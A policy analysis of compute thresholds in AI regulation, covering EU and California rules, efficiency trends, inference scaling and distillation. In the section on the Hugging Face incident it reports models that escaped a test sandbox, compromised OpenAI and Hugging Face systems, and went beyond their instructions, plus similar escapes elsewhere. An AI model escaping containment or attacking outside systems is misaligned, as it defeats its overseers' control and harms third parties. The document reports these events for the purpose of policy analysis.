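The Commission's 30 per cent margin adds to the uncertainty. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. An error within the permitted margin could put any model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 on the wrong side of the threshold. The margin matters little for Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which are both far outside that range.

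### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it. A company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the change is significant enough. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The test is relative because the same data takes more operations on a larger model. If the modifier trains all the active parameters in the ordinary way, 6 × P cancels out of the comparison, and the test becomes whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens.

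Thomson Reuters's legal model is a useful case. Chen and colleagues put the company's further training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Qwen has 17 billion active parameters. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it reported for the previous generation, Qwen3:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A third of that is 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson Reuters used well under half that amount, so it would not become a provider. It would become one only if Alibaba had trained Qwen on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens.

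The result is very different if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. The Commission then substitutes a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) if the original model has no systemic risk, and one a hundred times higher (a third of 10^25) if it does. Thomson Reuters's training used fourteen times the lower threshold, so a company in its position has good reason to make and keep a reasonable estimate of the original model's compute.

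Becoming a provider is usually a modest burden. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. The burden is much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as a systemic-risk model too and the modifier must meet the full set of duties.

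Under the one-third test, a model can also exceed 10^25 operations without any company owing the heavier duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company added less than a third, so it is not a provider under the test, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to count those operations and notify the Commission, which treats a provider's later work as part of the same model. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

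California's law appears to have a similar gap. SB 53 counts compute from the original run and later changes towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. If two unrelated companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations, it seems the model would count as a frontier model but neither company would count as a frontier developer.

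### What the developer has to record

A notification to the European Commission must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. Developers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. They do not have to use both methods.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who advised the Commission, wanted developers to report more. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* recommends that developers report the results of both methods. It would also require them to report the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. An official can use those figures to repeat the check on DeepSeek-V3. An implied utilisation of 90 per cent would probably mean that the developer had left out some chip hours, while 5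 per cent could mean that the chips had done training the developer did not declare.

So that others can check the total, the developer should record each stage of training separately, as in the table above. Each entry should give the dates, the starting weights, the number of active parameters, and the number of tokens processed and generated. It should also give the chip type, chip hours, numerical precision and utilisation. Stages that the developer excludes need entries too, with the reason, so that an official comparing the total with the chip hours can account for the difference. The amount of discarded synthetic data is the easiest figure to lose, because the developer may delete the text long before anyone asks how much there was. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing data can confirm the chip hours, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out.

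The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep counting for as long as it works on the model. For example, if the total is 9.7 × 10^24 operations at release, an update that uses another 4 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning would push the model over the threshold.

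## Checking whether the line still catches the most capable models

Even an accurate count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Lawmakers set a fixed threshold, but methods and budgets change. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so they can stay below the threshold while building models that once would have exceeded it. Larger budgets also push more models over the threshold, including some that are much less capable than the best.

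### Better methods and bigger budgets

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If g is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the law passed takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Soon after that, a developer could reach it below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The compute needed falls tenfold in 3.3 years if it halves each year, in 2.1 years if it drops to a third each year, and in 1.4 years if it drops to a fifth.

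Training budgets are growing at the same time. The table assumes that the largest training run was exactly at the threshold when the law passed and has grown fourfold a year since, roughly the rate Heim and Koessler use.

| Years after the law passed | Compute needed for the original capability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
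| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After two years, a developer could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match the model that worried lawmakers, and would owe no duties. A developer that used slightly more than 10^26 would be covered, although the largest run used sixteen times as much. The covered developer's model would be far behind the frontier but more capable than any that existed when the law passed, because it would combine the same compute with better methods.

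Whether the law should cover that second model depends on its purpose. If lawmakers fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, stronger models elsewhere don't make this one safer, though better defences might. The threshold should then fall as methods improve. If they mainly fear unfamiliar dangers that will appear first in the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, which is a reason to focus on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against others.

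Epoch AI points out that lawmakers could lower the threshold on a schedule if better pre-training were the only change, but doubts that this would be enough, because some kinds of training now yield much more capability per operation than others. Reinforcement learning added only about a fifth to the compute used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 10 to 71 per cent. Using the same extra compute for ordinary pre-training would probably have done little. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, and no single value of g will convert an old threshold into an equivalent new one. Distillation and longer reasoning at run time further weaken the link between training compute and ability.

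### How many models will pass each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each of two fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. The thresholds were the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in an American rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025, from Epoch AI's data | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
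|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from the total computation available for AI. One estimate, from Epoch AI's database of notable models, is that training compute grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Another, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips devoted to AI work, gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, a weighting they call subjective, and got 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other uses.

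Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest run's share of each year's total limits how many developers can train at that scale, to at most two if the share is half and twenty if it is 5 per cent. The simulation draws this share from a range of 5 to 50 per cent, then adds models to each size band until the band's compute runs out.

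The historical data also show why more new models pass a fixed threshold each year. If models are grouped into tenfold bands by training compute, each band has received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the band below it, so each contains a similar number of models. Each time the largest run grows tenfold, the number of new models above the threshold each year rises by one band's worth. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would avoid this growth. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. But this threshold would rise about fourfold a year, and models would cease to be covered by the law even if their abilities were as dangerous as before.

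Under the median forecast, an office that supervises models above 10^25 would take on about three new models a month between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or about six at the upper end of the range. The number of companies would be smaller, since one developer can release several models. EU law would not cover models released only in China, but it would cover some companies that modify other developers' models, and the forecast leaves those companies out. Epoch AI's database also omits many lesser-known models, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

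The forecast covers only compute budgets, not capability, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how many dangerous models will fall below each threshold. It also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among models much as they did up to 2023. If they can build the most capable models with smaller training runs and use the spare chips for research or for serving customers, fewer models will exceed 10^26 FLOP than forecast.

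### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They included models that advanced the frontier of capability, and some used considerably less compute. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems take on more of the research. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent.

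*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes post-training, so it does not leave out reinforcement learning, which might have been a large omission. Neither account lists the models, gives a total for any of them, or describes how Anthropic treated synthetic data, discarded attempts or the training of any larger model that it distilled. Some of those items count under the EU's rules, and they could move a model from just below 10^26 to just above it. They would matter much less for a model that used a fraction of that amount.

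"Most" also allows for Anthropic's largest models to be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Mythos and Fable, the company's most powerful model families, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. If even one exceeded 10^26, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law and is still regulated. But the disclosure does mean that a company with comparable methods could build models close to the frontier, never train one above 10^26, and owe nothing under the three state laws.

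Outside estimates of compute can be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Nesov, who had been studying the Opus 4 models closely, guessed that they used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he considered a figure about four times lower, roughly 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. He also revised his assumptions about the model's size, its numerical precision and how fully the chips were used. Counts of models above 10^26 rely on similar guesses wherever developers publish nothing, so Kumar and Manning's starting figure of two is uncertain.

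The disclosure also bears on proposed international agreements to slow AI development. Under one of them, Plan A, as backslashN describes it, governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and could then safely let researchers publish better algorithms. If dangerous models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, he reasoned, and methods developed since then cut the compute needed to a third, reproducing it would still take about 10^26 operations.

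Those figures are guesses, but if they are right, the American threshold has no margin. Another threefold improvement would cut the compute needed to 3.3 × 10^25, and a developer could then build a model as capable as Fable 5.0 without coming under any law with a 10^26 threshold.

### Estimates of how fast methods improve

The disclosure is good evidence that efficiency has risen, but it doesn't show how fast. Measuring the rate would require the compute totals of two equally capable models from different years. Nesov inferred the factor of three from charts of pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before its later training. That factor describes one set of improvements that became available in 2026, not an annual rate.

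Changes in pretraining loss are hard to translate into capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. His comparisons, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), include three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The OpenAI comparison is less reliable because the evaluations used different settings. Even so, both cases fit the pattern of R1-Zero, in which later training produced gains that pretraining loss does not measure.

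Loss can also improve faster than scores on capability tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's test scores did not accelerate to match, and researchers disagree about why. A regulator who used loss to adjust a threshold would therefore have changed it much more than one who used capability tests. Loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, so even a perfect record of it would not isolate the effect of better methods.

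The rate may also be changing. If AI systems speed up the search for better methods, as McCandlish expects, a rate measured on data from earlier years will be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating the company's research, but outsiders can check little of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain.

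Lawmakers therefore have good reason to expect the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling, perhaps faster than before, but they have no reliable rate to write into an automatic adjustment. If it falls twofold, threefold or fivefold a year, the equivalent of 10^26 after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^24. Thresholds set at those levels would cover quite different groups of companies.

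### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, outside the scope of regulation.

The break-in happened during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was running its models with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

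Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reports that SB 53 did not apply, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake. But the compute threshold may not be the reason. Pho contrasts SB 53 with the broader SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. That bill also used 10^26, so if it would have covered the break-in, the difference must come from something other than the threshold. The kind of harm is an obvious candidate, since SB 53 addresses catastrophes and an intrusion that the victim shut down is far from one. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 could therefore still leave California without a duty that fits such a case.

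McCandlish's explanation would be convincing if OpenAI's models had used less than 10^26 operations, but he says Anthropic can't see how much compute other developers use. Unless OpenAI publishes the compute total for the models involved, the incident is better evidence that the law defines reportable harm too narrowly than that its compute threshold is too high.

On 18 November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published a review of the state's rules, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The governor's summary of the review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses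 on outside platforms. This description matches what happened at Hugging Face.

The review mainly recommends requiring companies to report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Wider incident reporting could directly cover a case like Hugging Face's, while a lower compute threshold would help only if the models involved had been below the existing one.

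The recommendations, which are not yet law, also include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Standards that applied to every company would not need a compute threshold. But testing is expensive, and a firm that fine-tunes a small model for its own customers could hardly afford as much of it as a large laboratory can. If the legislature adopts the testing requirement, it will still have to decide which companies need full testing.

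### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. The proposal is part of a framework aimed mainly at the federal government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as the US aviation authority can ground unsafe aircraft. The framework would also require outside audits and public disclosure.

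David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of his October 2026 post about a bill that, he says, Anthropic wrote and was circulating in Congress. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models near 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms.

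EconoTimes gives no evidence for the 10^27 figure, but it is plausible for the largest runs. Two models had exceeded 10^26 by April 2025, and fourfold annual growth from that level would reach about 10^27 in December 2026. Nesov makes similar guesses of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

The largest run is a poor measure of where the frontier of capability begins, though. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. If the largest run did use 10^27, a hundred times the threshold, then a rule limited to models within a factor of ten of that run would start at 10^26 and exclude those Claude models. Sacks wants the law to concentrate on companies at the frontier, but a high compute threshold would now miss some of their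 models.

Whether 10^25 is a stricter rule or only an updated one depends on the starting date. President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability had halved every year since then, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 would be about 1.2 × 10^25, close to Anthropic's proposal. If it had fallen to a third every year, the equivalent would be 3.3 × 10^24, and 10^25 would be more lenient than the original. But if we count from September 2025, when California's SB 53 became law, even the faster rate would bring 10^26 down only to about 2.7 × 10^25. Efficiency would have to rise almost sevenfold a year to justify 10^25 as an update, so Anthropic is probably asking for a stricter rule than California's.

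Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover more models. In April 2025, fifteen times as many models had exceeded 10^25 as 10^26. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that ratio falls to about two by the end of 2028 as training compute grows across the industry. The number of additional models covered still rises, from 28 to about 84. Even at the top of the forecast range, the lower threshold would cover 306 models from a smaller number of developers, which is far from most of Silicon Valley.

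The burden on small firms depends on the second condition, a financial test. As The Decoder describes it, Anthropic's framework covers developers above 10^25 operations only if they also meet this test, and one way to meet it is to make more than $500 million from AI. A start-up with little revenue would not qualify that way, even if it could pay for a run of that size. Sacks was criticising a bill, which may not contain the same conditions as the June framework. If the bill dropped or weakened the financial test, his complaint about small firms would be sound.

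He also has some reason to say "eventually". As computation gets cheaper, a training run of 10^25 operations will soon cost less than many start-ups spend on salaries. The compute condition would then exclude few serious developers, and the financial test would mostly decide which companies the rule covers. The rule would be close to an entity-based trigger, with a compute threshold mainly to exclude large companies that don't train substantial models. A financial test fixed at $500 million would also cover more companies as the AI market grows, unless Congress raised the amount.

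Anthropic's McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 might affect the company more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models below 10^26. Anthropic plausibly does have more such models, but it can't confirm this without its competitors' figures. The burden also depends on what a developer already has in place. If Anthropic's largest models exceed 10^26, California's law has already required it to write a safety framework and set up incident reporting, which it can extend to other models with fairly little extra work. A competitor with ample revenue whose models all fall between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to create both from scratch.

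Developers that sell in Europe already face a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which has no revenue condition to protect start-ups. Sacks's objection applies more directly to that rule than to the one Anthropic has proposed.

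## Accounting for inference and for capability taken from other models

A model can be more capable than expected from its training compute if it uses a lot of compute for each answer, or if it learned from a stronger model that someone else trained. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would cover more models, but the measure would still not account for most of this extra capability.

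### How inference compute improves results

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the model has a trillion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to have the model reason at length. It generates intermediate steps before answering and uses them as input for later steps, so it can divide a problem into parts, detect an error and try another approach.

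*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, and with 500 attempts it is over 99 per cent. The right answer still has to be identified, which a test can do for a computer program and a proof checker can do for a formal proof. Without a checker, the system can take the most common answer, but if the model is right only once in 100 attempts, that answer will usually be wrong.

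A team of agents combines the two methods. One copy of the model divides up a job, other copies work on the parts with tools such as web search, and another copy checks the results. The team can do far more work than fits in one stretch of text if the job can be split into separate parts and the agents catch each other's mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2017, is an early example of how much inference compute can matter. When the trained network chose each move without looking ahead, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the same network searched through thousands of possible continuations, its rating rose to 5,185, far above any human player's, with no additional training compute.

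Further gains take increasing amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute often adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If it adds eight points, going from 60 to 84 per cent takes a thousand times the compute. Eventually the gains may stop, because a model can lose track of a very long chain of reasoning, a checker can accept wrong answers, and some problems are beyond the model however many attempts it makes.

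### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that inference scaling could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

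In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. The 0.7 is uncertain, because the research behind it gives a range of 0.5 to 1. But even 0.5 would make the model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, although its training used only a hundredth of that.

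A 100,000-fold increase in inference compute is practical for a few important tasks. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, are 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, which come to 6 × 10^25 operations for training. Increasing a 1,000-token answer 100,000-fold, to 10^8 tokens, takes 2 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 300,000 of the training compute. Doing this for every user would take far too much compute. Even with 1,000-token answers, total inference compute exceeds training compute after about 30 billion answers.

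Ord's main caveat is that, when he was writing, many methods of using more inference stopped helping at some point, and researchers needed considerable time to find better ones. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might have wasted most of it. But he also noted fast progress, with OpenAI showing its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The benefit also varies by task and is greatest where answers are easy to verify or where a person would need a long time to work through the problem. Officials therefore can't use a single conversion factor to estimate how much extra inference adds to a particular dangerous ability.

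Ord wrote when press reports suggested that pre-training had stalled at about GPT-4's scale. Training runs have kept growing, so the extreme case he considered, in which nearly all growth goes into inference, has not happened. But his objection to thresholds requires only that some models below the threshold become much more capable when run with more inference compute.

Ord suggests a possible two-tier fix. The law would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also cover models above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He thinks this would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

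Reasoning training has also become much more common since he proposed the rule. If nearly every new model can use long reasoning, the second condition excludes almost nothing and the threshold is effectively 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, was above that line, so only the condition on post-training could have excluded it. The rule would clearly have covered R1-Zero, its reasoning version. To apply the rule, a developer would have to record the pre-training total separately and document any training for long reasoning. A more precise version would measure how the model's test scores change with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual inference compute. These tests would show where the gains level off, but they require a trained model, so they could not trigger duties that begin before training.

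### What the training total hides

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can add more capability per operation than pre-training, as it did with R1-Zero. Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. o1-high also used more inference for each answer, so training does not account for all of the gain.

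Adding 10 per cent to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would bring it to 9.9 × 10^25, still below the American threshold, although its abilities might have changed a great deal. A law could give extra weight to operations used in reinforcement learning, but nobody knows how much, because the benefit of those operations depends on the strength of the pre-trained model and of the system that scores its attempts.

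The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at three companies, using published accounts for the two Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
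| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12 per cent without that model's product family. All of these figures measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

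Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI puts R&D compute at $4.1 billion and inference at about $2.7 billion, or 40 per cent of the two combined. The share spent on serving customers therefore seems to have fallen, although the 2025 figures come from press reports and an estimated profit margin. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous six months combined.

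Suppose Anthropic spent $6 billion of the $8.9 billion on R&D, and its final training runs took a tenth of that, the same share as OpenAI's in 2024. Those runs would have cost about $600 million, or 7 per cent of the total, while serving customers would have cost several times as much. Inference can therefore far exceed a model's counted training compute, even at a company that spends most of its money on research. The accounting categories also differ from the technical ones. When a model writes practice attempts for reinforcement learning, it is doing inference, but the company will normally record the cost as R&D.

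Demand for inference is growing as people use more agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

### Why the second developer's bill is small

Distillation originally meant training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gave to each possible answer, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did in a 2015 paper. People now mostly use the word for training on text that a stronger model has written, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* classes as a kind of synthetic data. Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal outputs, so it is easiest for a company that owns both models. Meta did this with Llama 4, using a larger model, Behemoth, to train the smaller ones.

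Training a model on another model's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training took 3 per cent of the compute. The student needs less compute because the teacher has already searched for good solutions. A model that learns by reinforcement has to make many attempts before it finds one, whereas a teacher can supply the solution at once, along with the reasoning that led to it, and the student can use it many times. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer describes this as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

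The same report describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and the team trained on it once, the training took:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (10,750 × 5,000) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19

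That is less than one four-thousandth of 10^23, the EU's guideline figure for general-purpose status, and it excludes the computation OpenAI used to develop o1 and Alibaba used to train Qwen.

Adapting an open-weight model achieves the same saving more directly, because the second developer starts with the first developer's trained model. Thomson Reuters did this with Qwen. The EU's one-third rule compares only the operations Thomson Reuters added to the total for the original model.

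A later developer can also run fewer experiments, because it can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, or learn from them that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so with only three companies to compare, they consider the evidence inconclusive.

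### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models without permission. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens taken through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but consider it the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

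The criticism of the $5.6 million figure is fair in principle, but the advisory doesn't show how much difference the data made. The figure is for the original DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The advisory's list of teacher models for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out many months later and could have influenced only later versions. The figure also excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

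An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work considered it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

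Some technical writers also think distillation has a smaller effect than the agencies suggest. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models gives a student model an excellent start in learning to reason, but calls it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a developer first trains its model on up to roughly a million questions with high-quality answers, some of them from a stronger model. The developer then has to produce and filter more examples and do a great deal of reinforcement learning before the model is competitive. Lambert expects distillation to account for less of the final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning.

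The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect. Moonshot's dated training records could settle whether it used the data, but only a comparison between models trained with and without it would show how much the data helped.

For a compute threshold, how much a student model gains from distillation matters more than who copied whom. If Lambert is right, the student's developer still has to do most of the reinforcement learning itself, and the law already counts that compute. If the agencies are right, the student's compute total leaves out the main source of its abilities. Even then, Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

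### Counting a teacher's compute

One fix would be to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then on 10 billion more generated by a teacher model. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| What the total includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
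| The student's own training | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Also the computation the teacher used to write the text | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Also a share of the teacher's training, equal to its text's share of the student's tokens | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10^26 |

Generating the text takes only 10^22 operations, too few to change the rounded total. The EU already counts these operations if the text is not public, but it does not count the teacher's own training. Counting a share of that training in proportion to the tokens the teacher generated would also add little, because they make up less than a thousandth of the tokens the student was trained on. Counting all of the teacher's training would put the student far above the American threshold, but the same rule would also cover a university team that trained a model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers, even if the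 model learned little from them.

No known formula gives a sensible figure between these extremes. Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and a smaller one sometimes works better. Even an accurate figure for the teacher's training compute is therefore a poor guide to what the student gained.

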